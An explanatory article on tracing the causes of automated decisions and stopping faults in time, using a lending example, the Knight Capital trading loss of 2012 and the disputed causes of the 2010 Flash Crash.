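# Tracing the causes of fast, large-scale automated decisions and overseeing them in time

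## What do attribution and oversight mean for automated decisions?

A loan officer who misreads an applicant's income makes one wrong decision, then reads the next application afresh. Lending software with the same fault misreads the income of everyone who filled in the form the same way, and it can reject a thousand people before anyone at the bank checks. Someone then has to find out what went wrong and stop it. Both tasks are easier with a loan officer, because her manager can ask her how she reached her decision.

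Institutions now leave many important judgments to software. In *Decision Time*, Susser (2022) lists who gets credit, who gets a job offer and how much risk a criminal defendant poses. Firms also use software to trade shares, take down posts and answer questions from hundreds of millions of people. An *automated decision* is a choice that software makes and carries out without a person approving that particular choice. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells personal agents called dots, which act without waiting for a prompt. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a dot can sign in to websites once its user has given permission, but the user confirms every payment. The dot's choices of what to click on a website are therefore automated decisions, but its payments are not, because the user approves each one, carefully or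 not.

*Causal attribution* means establishing which event, component, change or actor made an outcome happen. *Timely oversight* means noticing a fault and stopping or correcting it while most of the harm can still be prevented. In *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies (including AI systems)*, a draft for a Council of Europe expert committee, Yeung (2018) likewise separates responsibility for past conduct from duties to prevent bad outcomes, and argues that a society needs both.

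### The but-for test

Attribution usually starts with the *but-for test*, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. If an applicant would have got her loan without the bank's update last night, the update caused the refusal. Whoever applies the test needs a way to find out, or at least estimate, what would have happened. *Causes of Effects via a Bayesian Model Selection Procedure* (2018) treats the answer as the probability that a particular person would have escaped the outcome had the alleged cause been absent.

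The but-for test fails when two causes are each sufficient alone. Suppose the bank installed two faulty updates on the same night. One drops the applicant's second income, and the other files her address under a district where the bank does not lend. Either fault is enough for a refusal, so removing only one update would not change the outcome, and the test wrongly implies that neither caused it. An engineer who removes recent changes one at a time, putting each back before trying the next, will see no improvement and may conclude that neither update is at fault. Legal theorists address this problem with the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. Both updates qualify. But the NESS test helps only someone who already suspects the right set of conditions, and the engineer did not.

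Causes that do harm only in combination create a different problem. Suppose the new update lets applicants leave the income box blank if they upload a payslip, while a years-old rule treats a blank box as an income of zero. Together they cause an applicant to be refused a loan that she would get if either were removed, so both are but-for causes. The decision to accept payslips at all is also a but-for cause. The but-for test therefore doesn't single out any one cause, and each team can correctly say that its component works as designed. Testing the components separately finds no fault, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Twenty recent changes make 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations.

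Real systems contain many such arrangements. Yeung describes a "many hands" problem, in which individuals, organisations, machine components, algorithms and users all contribute to what an AI system does, and notes that separate algorithmic systems can interact in ways that nobody predicted. When the but-for test identifies six causes, an investigator has to choose among them on other grounds, such as which was easiest to change or whose job it was to check. These are reasonable questions, but the investigator can't answer them by experimenting on the software.

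### Groups and individuals

In 2014 more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. Dawid and Musio (2021) recount in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* that the women had to prove first the general claim that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then the specific claim that it had caused theirs. The court ruled for Pfizer. It found the general claim unproven at the three lower doses but open to consideration at the highest, 80 mg. It found the specific claim unproven in both of the cases the plaintiffs had picked out for closer attention.

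The same two questions arise for software. A system's *population effect* is how much it changes the frequency of an outcome across everyone who uses it. *Individual causation* is whether the system caused the outcome in a particular case. The philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that the effects of causes are far easier to study than the causes of effects, and *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) treats his remark as a neglected warning.

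Dawid and Musio explain why using Juanita, one of the two cases selected in the Lipitor suit. Before she takes the drug, it is uncertain whether she will develop diabetes, but data on people like her can supply a probability. Once she has taken it and fallen ill, both events are known. The relation between them is still uncertain, and nobody can observe it directly or count how often it occurs.

We can answer the population question with a *control group*, a set of comparable people or cases not given the change, which shows what would have happened without it. Suppose the bank sends 1,000 random applications through its updated software and another 1,000 through the old version. The new version refuses 150 and the old one 100. The population effect is about 50 extra refusals per thousand, with some uncertainty from chance differences between the two samples.

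Random allocation matters here. Dawid and Musio give the example of a doctor who prefers to give sicker patients one of two treatments. Patients on that treatment will do worse even if the two are equally good. A bank that tries an update first in its busiest branches has the same problem, called confounding. It may still be able to correct for the difference, but only if it knows how the branches were chosen and has data on whatever guided the choice.

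Even a well-run experiment cannot show which of the 150 refused applicants were refused because of the update. If the update only turned acceptances into refusals, it caused 50 of the refusals, or one in three. But it may also have accepted people whom the old version would have refused. If it accepted all 100 of those, then it caused all 150 refusals. The totals are the same in both cases, so for a randomly chosen applicant among the 150, the probability that the update caused her refusal lies between one third and one. Dawid and Musio find that further information about a case can narrow such a range but cannot in general reduce it to a single value. The range also depends on which group she is placed in, since the figures for applicants of her age may differ from those for applicants in her trade. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) concludes that epidemiologists' testimony about groups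 bears at best indirectly on any one person. The same is true of other evidence about groups, which is a large part of why cause is so difficult to prove in law.

Simple software has an advantage over a drug because its decisions can be rerun. Nobody can rerun Juanita's three years without Lipitor, but the bank can put the same application through the old version of its software and check the result. That works if the bank kept both the application and the old version, and if the software always gives the same output for the same input. Replaying a question to an AI assistant is much less conclusive, because its answers often vary from one run to the next and the harm may depend on what the user did after reading one.

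### The time an overseer needs

Stopping a fault takes time, and the time has four parts. Someone must notice that something is wrong, diagnose the source, decide what to do about it, and carry out the stop. *Exposure* is the harm done between the start of a fault and its end. As a rough formula:

**exposure ≈ harm rate × (noticing + diagnosing + deciding + stopping)**

Only the time taken to stop the wrong decisions counts. In the bank example, suppose a faulty update goes live at midnight and wrongly refuses 100 people an hour. Nobody looks until 10 a.m., after 1,000 wrong refusals. Engineers then spend 20 hours finding the source, a manager takes an hour to approve the fix, and the engineers take another hour to install it. By then, the update has run for 32 hours and wrongly refused 3,200 people.

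Now suppose that the manager learns at ten o'clock that refusals have jumped and restores the old version without waiting to hear why. Noticing still takes ten hours, and deciding and stopping take one hour each, so exposure falls to 12 hours and 1,200 refusals. The engineers still need 20 hours to diagnose the fault, but it harms nobody during that time because the old version is running. Diagnosing the fault after the stop instead of before it therefore spares 2,000 people. Five-sixths of the remaining harm comes from the ten hours before anyone notices the jump, so the bank should next invest in noticing sooner.

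The manager cannot always stop the system first and find the cause later. She needs to know enough to pick the right thing to switch off, and if the bank has made a dozen recent changes, she may not. Stopping can also do harm. If putting the old version back delays 80 sound applications an hour, and the alarm has an even chance of being false, she is weighing an expected 50 wrongful refusals an hour against 80 delays. She would probably still stop, since a delay does less damage than a refusal, but in a hospital or a power grid, stopping could do more damage than continuing. A hasty restart can also wipe records that the engineers will want later, so faster oversight can make attribution harder.

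The formula also assumes a steady harm rate. When a fault spreads, the rate climbs, so the last minutes before the stop are the most harmful. Shortening any stage by an hour, even the first, brings the stop forward by an hour and so prevents the harm that would have occurred in that final hour, when the rate is highest.

People can be slow to notice a mistaken decision even when they are paying attention, because the information that would reveal the mistake may not exist when the decision is made. Susser imagines a tweet in which someone threatens to kill a friend. Moderation software might remove it at once, but later posts could reveal that the friend had lured the writer to a surprise party. Lending has a similar problem, because a person who is wrongly denied a loan leaves no repayment record to show that the denial was a mistake.

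### Speed, scale and opacity

Speed shortens the time available to intervene. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, even though this requires no understanding. Automated trading systems can respond to a price change in thousandths or even millionths of a second. At one order per millisecond, software sends about 250 orders in the time a supervisor takes to press the button. Speed also tends to raise the harm rate because, as Susser points out, a system can repeat a shorter decision more often in the same period.

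The formula can be rearranged to give the time an overseer has, which is the harm the organisation can bear divided by the harm rate. The trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, or about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a firm that could afford to lose $10 million would have had one minute to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the trading. The bank in the example had hours. No single response time is therefore timely in every setting, because one that would be excellent in one setting would come after all the damage in another.

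Even a rare fault can harm many people when a system is widely used. OpenAI wrote of "our collective 1.2B weekly users" in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published at the end of September, and in December Mediasat reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone. These are the company's own counts, but only the order of magnitude matters here. At that scale, a fault that harms one user in a million each week would harm about 1,200 people a week, yet be far too rare for most testers to encounter.

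Scale can also leave investigators without a control group, as when a company releases a change to all its users on the same night. They can compare this week with last week, but the difference will also include the effects of anything else that happened in between, such as a school holiday or a news story that led people to ask the assistant unusual questions. People who do not use the assistant are a poor substitute because they differ from its users in ways that may affect the outcome. A company of any size can keep a control group by holding the change back from some users, so to that extent the company chooses to lose the comparison when it releases to everyone at once.

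*Opacity* is the inability of an observer to tell why a system decided as it did, whether because of secrecy, complexity or missing records. It lengthens diagnosis and can also delay noticing. Yeung observes that automated systems often cannot provide an explanation of their logic that the affected person would understand, and an applicant who never learns why she was refused has little basis for a complaint. A bank that stops the system before diagnosing the fault keeps most of this delay from adding to its exposure. The difficulty returns when the bank must decide whether a new version is safe to switch on and its engineers still do not know what went wrong.

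## Why did Knight Capital lose $460 million in 45 minutes?

Engineers can take too long to find a fault even in software that is not opaque. Knight Capital was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy or sell shares so that others can trade without waiting for a partner. By 2012 it handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August, one of its servers ran old code that kept trading after it had filled customers' orders, and this went on for 45 minutes. Five days later, Knight sold investors about 73% of the company for $400 million to stay in business.

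The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, published a detailed account of the morning 14 months later in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the order's findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

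### How the fault arose

Knight's order router, SMARS, filled each customer's order by sending smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending child orders once the customer's order was filled. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and each child order bought 100, the counter ended the buying after ten. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence so that another application could use it. They did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. This did no harm for seven years because Knight was not using the function.

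The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new program for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote code to handle these orders and meant it to replace Power Peg. The programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. On a server with the new code, an order marked "yes" would go to the new function.

Technicians began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. One technician failed to copy it to the last of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed. Installing the code gradually did not expose the mistake either, because the exchange's program had not yet started.

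When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled but did not pass this on to the router. Knight ended up with more than 4 million completed trades from 212 customer orders, an average of about 19,000 per order. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

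Under the but-for test, the loss had at least four causes. Knight could have prevented it by deleting Power Peg in 2003, retesting it in 2005, choosing a fresh flag, or copying the new code to the eighth server. The technician's failure to copy the code came last and is the easiest to blame, but it would have been harmless without the other three. The SEC, however, based its case on the firm's missing controls. It said that a simple double-check of the installation could have caught the missed server, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the disabled counter.

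### Warnings before and after the opening bell

Some flagged orders were for pre-market trading. From about 8:01 a.m., they caused an internal system to send emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The SEC considered the emails a potential opportunity to fix the fault in time. They might not have alarmed a reader, though, because someone who knew that Knight had abandoned Power Peg years earlier might have expected the function to be disabled. After 9:30, staff were looking for a fault but still did not use the emails, which named both the router and the function.

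When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in an account called the 33 Account. They could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from, because the account collected several kinds, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it.

The monitoring screen, PMON, did not display limits, so staff had to know them already. It sent no automatic alerts. It also fell behind and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy, which was when staff most needed it.

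Most of Knight's checks on orders came before the router, SMARS, so they could not catch an error that the router made. Knight also had no adequate way to compare the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it. Such a comparison would have been easy to interpret, because 212 orders went in and several million came out. The router did have a price cap, but it did not cover orders for the exchanges' opening auctions that Knight received before the market opened, and all 212 were such orders.

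Knight could have built an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups already had software that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC faulted it for not asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

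People outside the firm also noticed the trouble early. The exchange's chief executive said that it contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced, *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*). A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), puts the first call at about 9:35. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but in both accounts Knight knew of a problem with most of the 45 minutes left.

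### The wrong diagnosis

Knight's technology staff searched for the source of the problem while the router kept trading. Financial Advisor's *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software* cites unnamed people who said the staff looked through eight sets of software before finding it.

At one point they did a *rollback*, returning the seven servers that had the new code to the earlier version. A rollback ended the harm in the earlier bank example, but at Knight it spread the fault from the eighth server to the other seven. The earlier version contained Power Peg, and customers' orders still carried the flag.

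The faulty server was still running its old code, which could still act on a flag that orders now carried. The staff reasonably suspected the new code, since the trouble had started the day it went into use, and removed it from the other servers. Those servers then had the same combination of old code and flagged orders.

Counting the orders leaving each server would have given Knight's engineers strong evidence that the new code was not the cause. All eight servers were receiving the same kind of order, and only the one without the new code was malfunctioning. The SEC does not describe anyone making this comparison, and staff may have had no quick way to make it because Knight did so little monitoring of the router's output.

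This fault was easy to explain by later standards. The software followed fixed rules, and its history was clear enough for the SEC to reconstruct the sequence of events back to 2003. Within two weeks, newspapers were reporting that old code had been reactivated. Yet readable software and good records were not enough for Knight to find the cause in time. A better-equipped firm might have found it much sooner, so the case does not establish the minimum time such a diagnosis takes.

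### What each minute cost

When the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more of 80 stocks than it had sold. In another 74 stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought, and it would have to buy those shares back. These unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion. The averages below spread the totals evenly over 45 minutes.

| Time running | Executions | Unwanted positions | Eventual loss |
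|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | about 1,480 | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | about 89,000 | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | about 444,000 | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

At the average rate, the 33 Account would have passed its $2 million position limit in less than a second. If software had enforced that limit, Knight might have had to raise it to avoid stopping ordinary business, but the account would have reached even a $100 million limit in about 41 seconds. Stopping at 9:35, around when the exchange reportedly first called, would have kept the loss to roughly $50 million.

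The losses did not build up evenly. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared trading volume across the whole exchange with its average over the previous seven days. Volume was 12% above average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third, and at 9:58 it reached six times the average before falling sharply. These figures include other people's trades, so they are only a rough guide to Knight's, but they suggest that Knight lost money more slowly than its average rate in the first five minutes and faster in the middle of the episode. The rollback would also have sped up the losses, because it spread the same error to more servers.

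*Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) explains that Knight's trades pushed up the prices of many stocks, and that the firm appears to have lost the money only when it sold the overvalued shares back at lower prices. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. The New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*.

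Knight therefore had to get rid of the rest. It had reduced its holdings to about $4.6 billion by the end of the day, according to the sources in Business Standard's *Knight Capital held $7 bn of stocks due to glitch* (2012), and Goldman Sachs then agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount. Knight ultimately lost about seven cents on each dollar of unwanted positions. Knight Capital (2012) reported $457.6 million in trading losses, or $461.1 million with related costs. No one could have calculated the exact loss when the orders stopped, because the price of getting out depended on the market and on the buyer.

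### The case for stopping before diagnosing

Knight's staff could have ended the harm by disconnecting the router from the market and, like the manager in the bank example, leaving the diagnosis for later. They did not need to know about the flag, the counter or the eighth server to do this.

A halt would have cost Knight some business, but little compared with the losses from the fault. Knight Capital's *Form 10-K* reports 2011 revenue of $1,404.5 million, or about $5.6 million per trading day. The fault cost that much, on average, every 33 seconds. Suppose closing the whole firm for a day would have lost $5.6 million, and searching for ten more minutes would have lost $100 million if the alarm was real. Closing would then have been cheaper if the alarm had more than about a 6% chance of being real.

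Staff could not have known these figures at the time, and a day's revenue does not include the damage to customers' trust. But staff could see the positions growing, and waiting did not keep Knight's business with its customers. City A.M. reported that Knight had to send clients to its rivals to complete their orders.

Knight also had less freedom to stop trading than many traders. Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) points out that other high-frequency traders could switch off as soon as they sensed trouble, whereas market makers like Knight had to stay open unless there was a major error. This may have made staff hesitate. The exception would surely have covered a router sending millions of unwanted orders, but someone first had to decide that the error was major, and the monitoring screen made that decision harder.

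Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, later objected to proposals for a "kill switch" that would cut a firm off from the market. In IEEE Spectrum's *"Knuckleheads" in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims*, he argues that such a switch might stop all of a firm's trading when only one area had a problem. The objection has some merit, because an overly broad stop harms customers whose orders are fine. But disconnecting only the SMARS router might have spared most of Knight's business, since SMARS generally carried about 1% or more of US share trading, against roughly 10% for the whole firm. To do that, staff needed to know which system was at fault, but not why, and the 97 emails named SMARS.

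Traders elsewhere expected a firm in Knight's position to act much faster. One, David Lauer, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two of faulty trading would have surprised him. But Knight had not given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. According to the Journal's sources, the exchange called the firm several times and then decided to shut it off.

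## What caused the Flash Crash of 2010, and why is it still disputed?

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 involved thousands of traders, and nobody has found a single broken machine that explains it. The SEC could trace Knight's losses to one server because the faulty orders all came from one firm. In about four and a half minutes on the afternoon of the Flash Crash, broad US share indices fell 5–6%, to lows 9–10% below the day's opening prices. Most shares had largely recovered by three o'clock. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash* that no economic news could account for so large and brief a fall. Staff at two regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation, and researchers still dispute parts of it.

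An exchange's *order book* lists the offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell that are waiting for a match, sorted by price. A trader who wants to sell at once takes the highest bid, then the next highest. A large sale therefore pushes the price down, and pushes it further when few bids are waiting. A market is *liquid* when it can absorb a large order without much change in price.

An *index future* is a contract whose value follows a share index, so an investor can use it to bet on the whole market or to insure against a fall. The E-mini, an index future traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A fund called SPY, whose shares trade like any company's, follows the same index. If the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, some traders buy the E-mini and sell SPY. This trade, called *arbitrage*, keeps the two prices together, but it also spreads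 a fall from one market to the other. *High-frequency traders* use software to buy and sell very rapidly, and they seldom hold much for long.

### The afternoon of 6 May

Share prices had been falling all day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed of Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute "without regard to price or time", according to the main official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes this description.

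Under that rule, more trading by other people could speed up the sale. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 1,800 in the next. If traders then passed the same contracts among themselves until a minute's volume reached 40,000, the program would aim to sell 3,600, even though no new buyers had arrived.

High-frequency traders absorbed the selling for nine minutes and then sold hard for three, according to the staff report as summarized in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. From 2:41 to 2:44 they traded 140,000 contracts, about a third of all E-mini trading, according to a passage quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, called this trading "hot potato volume," a phrase from his economists, in remarks reported in Euromoney's *Securities trading*.

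| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling E-minis |
| 2:41 | High-frequency traders turn to selling, and prices start to plunge |
| 2:44:27 | The prices of the E-mini and SPY come apart |
| 2:45:28 | The CME pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes |
| 2:49 | Accenture, a consulting company, trades at one cent a share |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling |
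| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

Arbitrage carried the fall into shares, where a second crisis developed. Many trading firms had set their software to hold back when prices moved beyond a safety threshold. This protected each firm, but when many withdrew together, some sellers could find no buyers. Their orders then matched "stub quotes", placeholder prices that no one expects to trade at. Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. More than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. The SEC (2010) counted 7.1 million trades between 2:40 and 3:00, so these were about 0.3% of the total.

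### Trigger, amplifier and background condition

A *trigger* is the event that makes an outcome start when it does. An *amplifier* makes the outcome larger once it has started. A *background condition* is already present and allows the trigger to do harm. In a forest fire, a dropped match could be the trigger, wind an amplifier and drought a background condition. The match and the drought both pass the but-for test, and without the wind the fire would have been smaller. Someone who blames the match and someone who blames the drought may both be right, because they are answering different questions. But someone who says that lightning started the fire contradicts the person who blames the match, because both are naming the trigger.

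The staff report combines all three. Its main lesson, as reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), is that under stressed conditions an automated large sale "can trigger extreme price movements", especially if the software ignores the price. The report also attributes the loss of liquidity to the interaction between selling programs and other trading software. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

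The but-for test also requires an alternative to the sale. "Without the sale" could mean that Waddell & Reed sold nothing, that it sold the same contracts over a whole day, or that its program stopped when the price fell too far. The crash might have happened under one alternative but not another. People who argue about the sale's role often don't say which one they mean.

### The sale as trigger

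Figures in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the futures trade publication FOW, lend some support to the staff's case. Between 2:32 and 2:45, among investors taking lasting positions rather than reversing their trades within minutes, sellers sold about 80,000 E-minis net and buyers bought about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of those sales. Without it, if everyone else had behaved the same way, sellers would have supplied about 45,000 contracts, fewer than the buyers took. Others would have behaved somewhat differently, since some bought only because the price had dropped and others sold for the same reason, but the program's sale was clearly large enough to matter.

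The sale was not enough on its own to cause the crash. The program sold 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts while the price was falling, at an average of about 2,700 a minute. It sold the remaining 40,000 in the five and a half minutes after the trading pause, at about 7,300 a minute, yet the price rose. Other traders' activity must have made the difference. By 2:45:28 p.m., traders were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The crash might not have happened without the sale, but it also required this shortage of buyers.

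Waddell & Reed replied that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the E-mini that day, as Rooney reports in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls the order large but basically unremarkable, but the staff found that it produced the largest change in any trader's daily position in the E-mini that year. Neither reply establishes whether prices would have crashed without the order. Even with many other investors trading, the order could still have been necessary for the crash.

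Eric Hunsader, who ran the market data firm Nanex, proposed a different trigger. He told Euromoney that one trader had bought 3,000 of Waddell & Reed's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, using up the bids at the ten best prices. Funds and shares then had to reprice at once, and the resulting burst of data overwhelmed the systems processing it. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, defended the staff's findings. Even if Hunsader was right about the resale, the original sale could still be a but-for cause, because the trader bought the contracts from Waddell & Reed.

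The disagreement is sharper over how the program sold. Nanex argued that the program never submitted orders that could execute immediately, which would mean it waited for buyers and did not chase the price down. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the firm's trading data and found that half its sell orders were market orders, which take whatever bids are available. This is strong evidence against Nanex's claim, though it does not rule out the 3,000-contract resale.

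CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, defended its market differently. It compared how far prices moved within each minute and found that, near the height of the crisis, the E-mini's range was as little as a fifth of SPY's. CME Group inferred that the futures order book was deeper and more resilient. But the comparison favours the E-mini most between 2:45 and 2:50, mostly after the pause, when the E-mini was recovering and trading in shares was at its most chaotic. It provides little evidence about the preceding four minutes. Aldrich and colleagues found that prices fell first in the futures market.

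### High-frequency traders as amplifiers

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with a code for each account. From more than 15,000 accounts they picked out those that bought and sold throughout the day while keeping their holdings small, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. The 16 together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. They could not have bought and kept 75,000 contracts, and they had no obligation to do so.

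The researchers then tested, second by second, whether the relationship between these traders' holdings and the price changed during the crash. They found no significant overall change for the high-frequency traders as prices fell, but they did find one for slower intermediaries. Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts while prices dropped further, but the slower group kept what it had bought until after the pause.

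This does not clear the high-frequency traders, because behaviour that is harmless in a busy market can do damage in a thin one. On the three days before the crash, the 16 accounts made 34% of all sales that took a waiting bid, but 55% of those in the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a step, so they were good at selling just ahead of a fall. The next fall is small when plenty of buyers are waiting at lower prices, but on 6 May those buyers were disappearing.

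The researchers' wording changed over the years. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues said that these traders contributed to the crash by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. In the version published in 2017, they described how holdings and prices moved together but did not draw causal conclusions from this, because falling prices lead traders to sell and their selling lowers prices. This last position is the easiest to defend, but it leaves open whether the crash would have happened without high-frequency traders.

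The answer again depends on the alternative. If the high-frequency traders had kept their 2,000 contracts, the last part of the fall would probably have been smaller. If they had been absent all afternoon, the program would have had less volume to match, so it would have sold more slowly. But Waddell & Reed would have lost some of the buyers who absorbed its sales in the first nine minutes. Themis Trading blamed the "hot potato" volume and not the order, which takes account of how that volume sped up the program's selling but not of the buying that high-frequency traders provided.

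Aldrich and colleagues simulated a market to explore how its makeup might affect crashes. In their model, two high-frequency traders sell whenever the price has dropped two steps, and a third agent represents everybody else. They ran the simulation 100 times at each setting and counted a crash whenever the price moved more than 5% within about a minute.

| Share of turns taken by everybody else | Crashes without extra selling | Crashes with extra selling |
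|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| 50% | 53 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

In this model, ordinary traders leaving the market contributes more to crashes than the extra selling does, and many crashes happen without any large sale. The comparison probably understates the sale's effect on falls, because the crash count also includes sudden rises. Aldrich and colleagues describe the traders' rules as stylised. The simulation makes the staff's explanation more plausible by showing that such a mechanism can produce a crash, but it cannot show that this happened on 6 May.

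### Broken links between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue in *The flash crash* that a breakdown in arbitrage made the market fragile. Arbitrage normally connects a seller in Chicago to buyers in New York. When it stops, the seller has only local buyers. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. At the widest gap, sellers could get over 1% more for SPY than buyers had to pay for the equivalent E-mini. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, so they describe it as a victim of the crash.

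This account is compatible with the staff's, because a firm can be both a victim and a trigger. It is less convincing as an explanation of how the fall began. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down at about 2:44:27, when the E-mini had already been plunging for more than two minutes. The breakdown could have deepened the last minute of that fall, and it came before the worst trades in individual shares. Heavy selling could also have caused both the price gaps and the crash, which would explain why the shares with the earliest gaps crashed first even if the gaps did not contribute to the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

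Aldrich and colleagues found that the communication lines were working, since orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange kept responding to E-mini price changes within seven or eight milliseconds until the pause. They conjecture that arbitrageurs stopped because they had reached the limits on how much they could hold. These traders make money by buying in one market and selling in the other, but when prices move only one way, their positions pile up before they can close them. If they are right, falling prices disrupted arbitrage between the markets, and that disruption made the fall worse.

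### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader based in London, of contributing to the crash. They said he had engaged in spoofing, which meant placing large sell orders he intended to cancel, to give the impression that many people wanted to sell. The CFTC alleged that for part of the day his orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the E-mini order book and were almost equal to the entire buy side. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not settle whether the market would have crashed without him.

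According to the criminal complaint, Sarao typically added sell orders for 2,400 contracts, spread across the fourth to seventh lowest asking prices. Aldrich and colleagues used 34 days of trading data to measure how prices moved in the five seconds after such orders built up. On average, 2,400 extra contracts at those levels were associated with a fall of 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent. The E-mini fell about 500 basis points. If the estimated effect had recurred every five seconds for three and a half minutes, the total would have been less than one basis point. The estimate was also statistically significant only when 6 May was in the sample, as one would expect if Sarao happened to be spoofing on a day when prices crashed for other reasons.

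This test mostly measures ordinary days, and a small push might matter far more when buyers are already leaving. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that some trading software may have watched for orders deep in the book and helped to drive ordinary traders away, and that nobody can now disprove this. They also note that Sarao did the same thing on many days without a crash. His orders were therefore not sufficient on their own, though they may still have been necessary on 6 May. Even so, an effect this small gives little reason to believe that they were, and the government's claim remains the least well supported of the main accounts.

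Aldrich and colleagues add that Sarao could not have foreseen the crash, even if it would not have happened without his actions. US sentencing guidelines count the financial harm that an offender could reasonably have foreseen. A judge might therefore disregard a cause that an engineer trying to prevent the next crash would want to know about.

### The five-second pause

The CME's software paused trading when waiting orders could push the price too far too quickly. The limit for the E-mini was six index points, or roughly half a per cent. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. An auction then set a new starting price. According to the staff report, prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The pause is therefore often cited as an example of an automatic stop that worked in an event too fast for people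 to step in.

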